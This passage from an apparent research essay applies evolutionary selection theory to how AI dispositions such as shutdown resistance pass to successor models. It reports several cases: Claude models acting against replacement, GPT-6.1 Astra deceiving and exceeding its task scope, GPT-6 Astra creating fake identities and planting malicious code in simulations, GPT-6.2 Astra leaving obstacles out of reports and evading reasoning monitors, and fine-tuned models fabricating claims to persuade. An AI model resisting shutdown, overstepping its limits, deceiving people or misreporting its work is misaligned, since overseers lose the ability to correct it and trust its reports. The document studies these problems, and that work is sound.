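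The two teachers avoided harm in 25% and 56% of these scenarios. Their students did so in 31% and 59% when based on Qwen2.5, and in 28% and 52% when based on IBM's Granite. So most of the difference between the teachers carried over to students with other base models, through correct answers to questions unrelated to safety. These two student models showed the largest effects, however. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and it almost disappeared in Granite students. Further preference training made students more careful but didn't remove the harm-accepting teacher's influence.

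About 2% of the words or word fragments accounted for a substantial part of this influence. The two teachers would have continued the same text differently at those positions, often with ordinary words. Leaving these words and fragments out of training reduced the difference between the two Granite students by 59% and between the two Qwen students by 29%.

Reward models are a less obvious way to pass on dispositions. Roe and colleagues note that earlier models often write or rank the answers that developers use in preference training. In another of Tang and Yen's experiments, students wrote all the training text themselves and the teachers only scored it. Qwen students still avoided harm less often with the harm-accepting teacher (28%) than with the harm-avoiding one (36%), and for Granite students the figures were 33% and 43%. This is the closest evidence that a reused reward model could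 pass on a disposition. The comparison is imperfect because the scores came from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities, whereas a reward model usually gives each answer a single, much less informative score.

A specification is the easiest route to inspect because anyone with access can read its instructions about shutdown. But no comparable experiment seems to have tested how faithfully a reused specification reproduces a disposition in successive models.

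### Text about AI in the next pretraining set

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned but useful for goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training. The added documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text and covered scenarios like those in the first column of results but not the second.

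| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios the extra documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI still took the misaligned action much less often than the baseline (9% against 34%). But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also took it less often than the baseline, so post-training can reverse the effect of such documents.

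Training on text counts as inheritance when the text is about earlier models or comes from them. Suppose a developer abandons a model because it resisted shutdown. News stories and research papers about the incident could still make later models, including those of other companies, more likely to resist shutdown. Text about models that shut down on request could have the opposite effect.

### Why traits change together

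Selection for one trait can change another only if successors inherit the two together. Traits that seem unrelated can be closely linked. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with training data about medicine, finance and extreme sports.

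The leading explanation is that the model already represents bad behavior in a general way, and that shifting toward this general representation is easier than learning to misbehave in only one kind of task. Separately trained misaligned models have similar directions in their activations, and researchers have used this similarity to suppress misalignment across models (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026). It is still uncertain whether the same parts of the network produce the behavior each time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, which also suggests that the link between narrow and general misbehavior exists before that training.

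*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect very sensitive to minor features of the training data, which is a reason for caution. A few good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an artifact of response length.

Emergent misalignment makes it more plausible that the inherited covariance between capability and shutdown resistance, *G*ᵣ꜀ in Lande and Arnold's formula, isn't zero, but it doesn't show whether the covariance is positive or negative. Insecure code is a defect, so a developer selecting for good code would tend to reject models that write it, along with any dispositions they acquired with it. The danger is greater when models that behave badly also score well, as in reward hacking.

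A student model can also acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher with one preference changed a student's liking for 30 related things. A teacher that loved emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other preference gained more than the teacher's own. If dispositions transfer the same way, the student of a model that resists shutdown might instead resist interruption or replacement.

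### Shutdown resistance

No published experiment appears to have measured how much of one model's shutdown resistance its successor inherits. Tice and colleagues' scenarios include avoiding shutdown, but their results combine it with deception, power-seeking and other behaviors. Their models also chose between two written options, which is different from interfering with a real shutdown command. Tang and Yen's experiments come closer to a disposition that matters for safety, but they concern harm to humans rather than shutdown resistance.

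Shutdown resistance may not pass from teacher to student as easily as a love of owls does. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that is merely more likely to bring up the concept, and a model that often mentions shutdown need not resist it. Shutdown resistance also appears only when somebody tries to stop the model. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers refused requests almost every time a hidden trigger appeared, but students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this conditional behavior. Students trained on the teachers' word probabilities could inherit substantially more.

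## Release decisions on GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Experiments on inheritance show what one model could pass on to another, but developers decide whether a model has successors. They make most of these decisions in private, though outsiders could follow three of OpenAI's. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back when users objected, and retired it six months later. In September 2026, it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests.

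Releasing or retiring a model changes whether people outside the company have access to it. The model's fitness depends on what the developer carries forward to later models, and neither decision determines that.

| Model | Release | Withdrawal or retirement | What later models took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | April 2025 | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2025 (reversed), then February 2026 | Probably some of its conversational style |
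| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Shelved September 2026 | Its base model, if OpenAI kept to its plan |

Release can still raise fitness indirectly. A released model earns money that pays for later models. Its users produce ratings and conversations that the developer can train on, and what people write about it online may end up in later pretraining data.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

According to OpenAI, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

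A small calculation shows how this can happen even if nobody wants a sycophantic model. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on user ratings, and that user ratings make up a share *u* of the total reward. Flattery then changes the total by

−2(1 − *u*) + 3*u* = 5*u* − 2

Flattery loses 1.5 points when *u* is 0.1, so training discourages it, but it gains half a point when *u* is 0.5, so training encourages it. The effect changes sign at *u* = 0.4, even though flattery's scores from users and from the primary signal stay the same.

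Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests did not track it either. OpenAI weighed a few testers' impressions against favorable results and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

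The user trial was a poor check for this particular fault because it measured approval, which training had just rewarded. An update that had learned to please raters was likely to do well in the trial too. A second round of selection adds little protection if it uses nearly the same criterion as the first.

Training selected *for* agreeable answers, in Sober's sense, to the extent that their agreeableness earned them better ratings. It is harder to tell whether the launch decision did too, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, and users may have liked it for those changes. OpenAI could have tested this by giving some users a version trained without the new ratings signal.

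OpenAI's Model Spec, its written specification for its models, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. A specification may therefore be a weak way to pass traits on to later models when the rewards favor other traits. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also acknowledges that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects, which are correlated responses in Lande and Arnold's terms.

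OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The new system prompt changed the model's behavior but not its weights, so anyone who tested the model on Monday morning could have underestimated how sycophantic the weights still made it. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and argued that differences between them could explain some of the flattery, which would mean that part of it came from the system prompt rather than the weights.

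OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. It also committed to blocking launches over bad behavior, even when user trials look good and testers' impressions are the only warning. These changes affect which later models OpenAI will choose, even if none of them inherits anything from the withdrawn update.

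The speed of the withdrawal is encouraging, but hundreds of millions of people could notice the sycophancy that weekend, whereas few users would ever see shutdown resistance.

### The users who brought GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no notice. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this was still a large number of people, and some of them protested again.

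GPT-4o stayed in service for about six months after OpenAI had tried to replace it, because users who liked how it talked to them complained when it disappeared. Nothing in the public record suggests that GPT-4o acted to keep itself in service.

GPT-4o's warmth led people to defend the model, but calling it a self-preserving disposition for that reason would stretch the term to cover every product that customers miss. A model that acts in order to avoid replacement should behave differently when it learns it may be replaced. Researchers could test this by giving a model two sets of conversations that are identical except that in one set the user mentions planning to switch to a newer model. If the model is warmer, more flattering or more critical of its successor in that set, it has something closer to a self-preserving disposition. If it is equally warm in both, the user's attachment is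 enough to explain the protest.

Approval and attachment also influence different decisions. Approval affects launches, because developers compare average ratings of the old and new versions. Attachment matters mainly when a developer tries to remove a model, and an average can easily hide it. Suppose one user in 1,000 is deeply attached to the current model, and a company tests a replacement on 10,000 people while another 10,000 keep the old version. About 10 people in the test group are attached to the old model. If all 10 switch from approving to disapproving, the approval rate falls by 0.1 percentage points. With approval near 50%, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the company would probably not notice the attachment until it removed the old model and users complained.

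A trait that makes a few people very attached to a model can therefore keep it in service longer without making it more likely to be chosen for launch. As with Hendrycks's two AIs, longer service raises GPT-4o's fitness only if retiring it would have led OpenAI to reuse less of it in later models.

GPT-4o may also have contributed to later models through user feedback. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that feedback from people who preferred the model's conversational style and warmth had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Developers can deliberately copy a trait from a model they are about to drop, and OpenAI apparently did so here because users had asked for it. This selected for warmth, but it also made GPT-4o easier to replace, since a successor with a similar manner is a better substitute. The protest kept GPT-4o available only temporarily, though its warmth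 may have spread to models with far more users.

This would matter more for self-preservation if users became attached to a model because it discouraged them from leaving. If a model told lonely users that no other system would understand them, it could gain the same kind of protection, and a developer that listened only to the protests might copy that habit along with the warmth. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-4o. Developers may also respond to attachment by selecting against it. By May 2025 OpenAI was studying emotional reliance on its models, and after the sycophancy episode it promised to take great care over how people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

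### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra would have followed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do while pursuing a task.

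This is the clearest public case of a developer selecting against dispositions. OpenAI held back a model that promised to be more capable, citing how the model tended to behave. The decision also had commercial downsides. It came just before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the technology sound powerful, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The publicity explanation therefore seems weak, though outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short because OpenAI hasn't given them the test scores.

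Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI developers with dog breeders fits this decision well, but neither of the reported faults is shutdown resistance. Overstepping a task is related, since an agent that ignores its task's limits might also ignore an instruction to stop. The public reports don't describe how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved when someone tried to stop it.

The case is also mixed evidence on whether such faults increase with capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI tested it without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, never did. The next Astra model then apparently got worse at staying within its tasks. Differences in training are a more likely explanation than capability alone for this sharp fall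 and apparent rise within a month or so.

A good score on one test also may not carry over to another. On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. In these simulations, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. By shelving the successor, OpenAI showed that it will reject a model that fails its own tests, but a model with the same fault could pass those tests and be released.

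### What GPT-6.2 Astra may have inherited

Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model (the network before post-training) for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. If post-training had produced the deception, starting again from the base model and changing the post-training would remove it, but a tendency that came from pretraining would remain.

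OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the news of the shelving. That is probably too soon for an entirely new frontier model that owes nothing to earlier work, but it doesn't identify the parent. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether GPT-6.2 Astra descends from GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision to shelve the older model would have had a very different effect in each of these cases:

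| Where GPT-6.2 Astra started | Effect of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra's final weights | Delayed its public release, but left it as a direct ancestor |
| The same base model, with new post-training | Discarded what post-training had added and kept the rest |
| Another base model | Ended descent through the weights, though data and methods could still carry over |

In the first case, retraining would have produced any improvement, so that improvement would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. The shelved model would have had high fitness even though the public never used it.

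Product names don't show how models are related, because two models with the same version number may share a base model, a training method or only a release schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, and Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, calls it the first of the 6.1 series to be released publicly. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents it as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model.

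Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra give some idea of what the process produced, though they don't reveal the model's ancestry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

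Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible given the rise in test recognition, but the scores can't establish it, because they would look the same if the model's behavior outside tests hadn't changed. The rise also doesn't show that the shelving caused it. Screening on test scores can favor models that recognize tests, as in the imaginary laboratory, but recognition may rise with capability anyway. The summary compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't measure how much less deceptive the new model is than the one OpenAI rejected.

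An unreleased model could also influence later models by helping to train them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. If GPT-6.1 Astra graded answers or wrote training examples for later models, it could influence them even if they shared none of its weights. Nothing public indicates whether OpenAI used it this way.

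### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, along with future models that it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some Claude models, in tests, had taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hoped that making retirement less final would reduce this risk. It also cited the loss to users who value particular models, what researchers can still learn from old models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

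Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about later models, without promising to act on those preferences.

Stored weights have no successors unless someone uses them, so preservation alone gives a model no fitness. Anthropic keeps the weights of every released model, whether or not the model objects to retirement, so the policy creates no covariance between resistance and fitness. A company that kept only the models that asked to be kept, and then built on them, would be selecting for models that ask. A company would also be selecting for self-preservation if it extended a model's service whenever the model argued well for it in its retirement interview.

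The promise could still make later models resist shutdown less at run time, if they learn of it and if their weights are what they would otherwise try to protect. It offers much less to a model that wants to finish a task or have influence, because a model can do neither while it is in storage.

Preserving retired models would also let Anthropic retrain one alongside its successor and compare how they change. But the preservation promise covers released models and those in significant internal use, so Anthropic doesn't have to keep the many checkpoints it rejects.

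### The rejected checkpoints nobody hears about

Those checkpoints are the main gap in the public record. Outsiders usually learn only about the chosen one and, occasionally, a conspicuous failure, which can reverse the apparent direction of selection. Suppose a company's five candidates overstep their tasks in 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20% of tests. The company announces that it rejected the worst one and builds its next model from the candidate at 9%. Someone who knows about only these two would calculate an average of 14.5% and a differential of −5.5 points, which looks like strong selection against overstepping. The average of all five is 7.6%, so the true differential is +1.4 points, and the company's choice favored overstepping.

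OpenAI now makes some of its decisions well before a model is ready for release. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, and Jackson mentions other recent decisions to pause development over safety concerns. Earlier screening could well work better, but it also moves more of the selection to a stage that outsiders rarely see. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was close enough to release that its cancellation made the news.

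## Language-model agents bred in simulated markets

Researchers who run the selection themselves can see every rejected candidate. Pilgrim and colleagues ran selection in a simulated market for arithmetic. Agents that lost too much money went bankrupt, and altered copies of more profitable agents replaced them.

### How the market worked

Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In every round the agents got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Claude made the first 20 prompts by rewriting a plain two-sentence prompt 20 times, and it was allowed to change the prompt's structure, framing and constraints.

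Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or word fragment) they wrote. An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, Claude rewrote the prompt of an agent picked at random from the five with the highest profit per round.

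An agent that answers correctly with probability *a* gains 100 − 500(1 − *a*) units per round in the accuracy market, so it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market, it breaks even at 100 tokens. The first agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens, so the average agent lost a little over 200 units per round in each market and at that rate would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

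Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round removed two randomly chosen agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
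| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

By the end, some prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market included "Silence is mandatory".

The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because nobody told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. They also got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The Claude instances that rewrote the prompts had no access to the payment rule either.

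This precaution matters because models react strongly to being told that their survival is at stake. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose internet memes to invest in. When the instructions made staying in the game depend on a financial target, the models picked harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often, starting in the first round and with no selection. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent managing a company's financial files likewise faced dismissal if the company kept losing money. These experiments study how a model responds to a threat. If Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had known about bankruptcy, nobody could have separated their response to that threat from the effect of selection.

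### Why the neutral condition matters

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, although nothing there favored accurate agents. The rise is not statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve significance tests (*p* = 0.117, compared with 0.039 uncorrected). But ten runs are too few to rule out an effect from the rewriting, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule one out. It seems quite likely that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and that agents with more elaborate prompts do better arithmetic.

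Random removal makes the selection term of the Price equation zero on average, so a neutral condition estimates the transmission term. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition, so rewriting may account for about half of the rise. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition. Comparing only the first and last rounds would therefore have overstated the effect of selection in the accuracy market and understated it in the token market. Token use also rose in the accuracy market, but not significantly more than in the neutral condition, so that rise may not be due to selection.

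Bankruptcy removed about two agents per round in the token market, which matches the neutral condition, but only 0.74 in the accuracy market. Prompts in the accuracy market were rewritten fewer times, so any bias from rewriting had less chance to build up, and the neutral condition may overstate the role of rewriting there. A closer control would pair each market run with a neutral run that removes the same number of agents in the same rounds, but at random.

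There is independent evidence that rewriting has a direction of its own. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts through chains of 50 rewrites without any selection. They then fitted a line predicting a property of the final text, such as its toxicity, from the same property of the original:

*final value* = *I* + *s* × *initial value*

If the slope *s* is near zero, the starting text hardly matters, and chains that begin far apart end up close together. They converge on *I*/(1 − *s*), the point where the initial and final values are equal. Perez and colleagues found a stronger pull toward such values when the instructions were more open-ended. Pilgrim and colleagues' instructions for rewriting prompts were very open-ended, so a drift toward one style of prompt is unsurprising.

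Neutral content, which selection does not act on, can also serve as a control within a selected lineage. In the longer lineages of *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), this content drifted while content under selection adapted.

An earlier experiment shows how hard the results are to interpret without a neutral condition. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one agent can give resources to another, who receives twice the amount given. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those based on GPT-4o became less so, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed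 no reliable trend.

Selection probably contributed. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out, which happened in two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, which suggests a bias in how each model rewrites advice. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out the rewriting bias. Discarding half of the agents at random would have helped to measure it.

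Chance may have mattered too. The three Claude runs in which cooperation rose sharply began with average donations of 50% or more, while the two in which it did not began at 44% and 47%. Five runs are weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if a few founding strategies determine how cooperative a small population becomes.

### Accuracy fell although nobody priced it

The token market is a clean example of a correlated response. Pilgrim and colleagues set the payment rule, so they knew that accuracy didn't affect which agents survived. Accuracy still collapsed, because Claude does better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was about as strong within each condition, including the neutral one, so selection didn't create it. In Sober's terms, selection *for*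 short answers led to selection *of* wrong ones.

The experiment shows that selection on one trait can ruin another in a population of AI agents, even if no agent intends this. It is weaker evidence about how often this will happen. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one type of task, arithmetic, which they chose because researchers already knew that accuracy and token use are correlated in it. They also adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instructions in a pilot. They did not measure any self-preserving trait, and the agents knew nothing about bankruptcy, so they could hardly have resisted it.

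Agents passed on only their prompts. They all ran on the same weights, so selection could only find prompts that brought out something Claude Sonnet 4.6 could already do. The closest real-world equivalent is a company that copies the prompts of its most profitable agents. An operator could undo 25 rounds of evolution by pasting in the original prompt, whereas a disposition in the weights would be much harder to remove. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to studying selection on weights. It uses the Price equation to track traits that change during post-training even though the reward function doesn't explicitly target them.

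The buyer in the token market is also unusually careless. It keeps paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten, whereas a customer who checked the arithmetic would soon stop. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that this would happen for tasks people verify, but point out that people can't or don't verify everything. People could easily fail to check for shutdown resistance, for example.

### Experiments in which competition increased deception

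Three other experiments come closer to harmful dispositions than bad arithmetic does, but none of them selects among agents.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. Selection acted on messages, and fine-tuning carried its effects into the model's weights. This is closer to how developers change a model than rewriting its prompt is.

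Harmful behavior became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior that El and Zou examined, but the increases varied widely in size. When training also taught Qwen to predict the audience's comments, the share of its social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper's headline figure of 14% more deceptive marketing is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's sales pitches, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation on social media fell. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased, but disinformation in election messages didn't change on average.

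El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. A neutral control would fine-tune the same model on one of the two messages, chosen at random each time. Without this control, one can't tell how much of the change comes from the audience's preferences and how much from training a model on its own writing.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning. Their models played prosecutors in historical criminal trials and were rewarded for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

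Wei and colleagues also measured which of 42 persuasion tactics were associated with success, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change beliefs were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, and training amplified them most. Logical argument was also associated with success. This analysis is similar to measuring a selection differential and has the same weakness as in Arnold's bugs. Because it examines one tactic at a time, a tactic could look effective just because persuasive speeches tend to include it.

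In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for contracts, with GPT-4o as the client. After a bidding session, the bidder learned whether it had won and rewrote its own instructions once. This is individual adaptation, since no bidder left the market or had successors, though the paper calls it evolution. When GPT-5 was not given permission to deceive, its win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

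Even before any rewriting, and without permission to deceive, the bidders told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model. Feedback seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. The size of the increase is uncertain because the starting figures appear inconsistent. They come from sessions with only one turn, so the share of turns with a falsehood should equal the share of sessions with one, but Ying and colleagues report 64% and 94% respectively for GPT-5.

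The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that a rare alternative can't displace once nearly everyone follows it. Testing this would require putting a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and letting both leave successors. The "neutral" condition doesn't control for competition either, because its bidders still find out whether they won, even though they get no advice about honesty.

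### Adapting the market to shutdown resistance

To study shutdown resistance in this way, researchers would need longer, interruptible tasks. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) provides a suitable test, which inserts a request to stop into a recorded session of an agent at work and checks whether the model stops. Since every agent gets the same recorded history, a fast agent can't avoid the request by finishing early. The model can also check a signature to confirm that the request came from its operator, which is important because stopping isn't always the right response. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid stop requests in files that the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32.

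Prompts affect shutdown resistance, which is necessary for selection on prompts to change it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which an instruction to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Differences in prompts might therefore produce a lot of variation in shutdown resistance in some models and very little in others.

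The agents would again know nothing about the payment rule. Four conditions would cover the main possibilities.

| How agents earn money | Where stop requests occur | Meaning of more resistance than in the neutral condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for finished tasks | Only in separate, unpaid tests | A correlated response to selection for capability |
| Payment for finished tasks | During paid work | Selection for resistance, a correlated response, or both |
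| Payment for finished tasks, with a fine for ignoring a request | During paid work | The fine is too weak to cancel the other effects |
| No payment; agents leave at random | Only in separate, unpaid tests | This is the neutral condition |

The second condition needs care, because the experimenters could get almost any result by changing how often they interrupt. Suppose a finished task pays 100 units. Let *c* be the probability that an agent finishes a task if it keeps working, *q* the share of tasks in which the operator asks it to stop, and *r* the share of those requests that it ignores. Its average earnings per task are

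100*c*(1 − *q* + *qr*)

If *c* is 0.6 and the operator interrupts 5% of tasks, an agent that always stops earns an average of 57 units per task and one that never stops earns 60. An agent that always stops but finishes 65% of its uninterrupted tasks earns 61.75, so a five-point increase in completion rate raises earnings more than ignoring every interruption does. If the operator interrupts half of all tasks, never stopping doubles an agent's earnings from 30 to 60. Selection for resistance in such a market would be weak evidence about real deployments unless the interruptions were about as frequent as real ones. Ignoring a request gains an agent 60 units on average, so a fine of more than 60 units removes the advantage however often the operator interrupts.

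Low rates of resistance would make a trend hard to detect. Across the seven models Biyani and colleagues tested with the signature check in place, agents failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the type of task. At a rate of 1%, testing each of 20 agents once per round would produce an average of one failure every five rounds, which is far too few. The researchers could run hundreds of tests per agent, or start with a model that resists more often, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, which failed to stop in 11.7% of tests on command-line tasks.

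The neutral condition would matter at least as much here as in the arithmetic market. A model that rewrites prompts might add a line about obeying the operator because of its own safety training, or drop such a line when it shortens a prompt. Resistance could then fall or rise over the generations regardless of what the market rewarded.

Agents could inherit the choice of model as well as prompts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who copied more successful users' choice of model and the attitude they asked it to take, with occasional random changes to either. That would allow selection among models with different training, but it wouldn't produce new ones. To produce those, the researchers could fine-tune each successor on the work of the most profitable agents, as El and Zou did with winning messages. In the neutral condition, they could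 fine-tune successors on the work of agents picked at random.

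## AI systems that design their successors

In the simulated markets, Claude rewrote prompts without knowing what the market paid for. In other experiments, AI agents rewrite their own code to do better on a test. These agents design their successors, but humans set the score that determines which agents reproduce.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with coding tests.

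They began with a single coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small program that let it run commands and edit files. The agents could rewrite this program, including its prompts and tools, but the model's weights never changed. To make each new agent, the system picked a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

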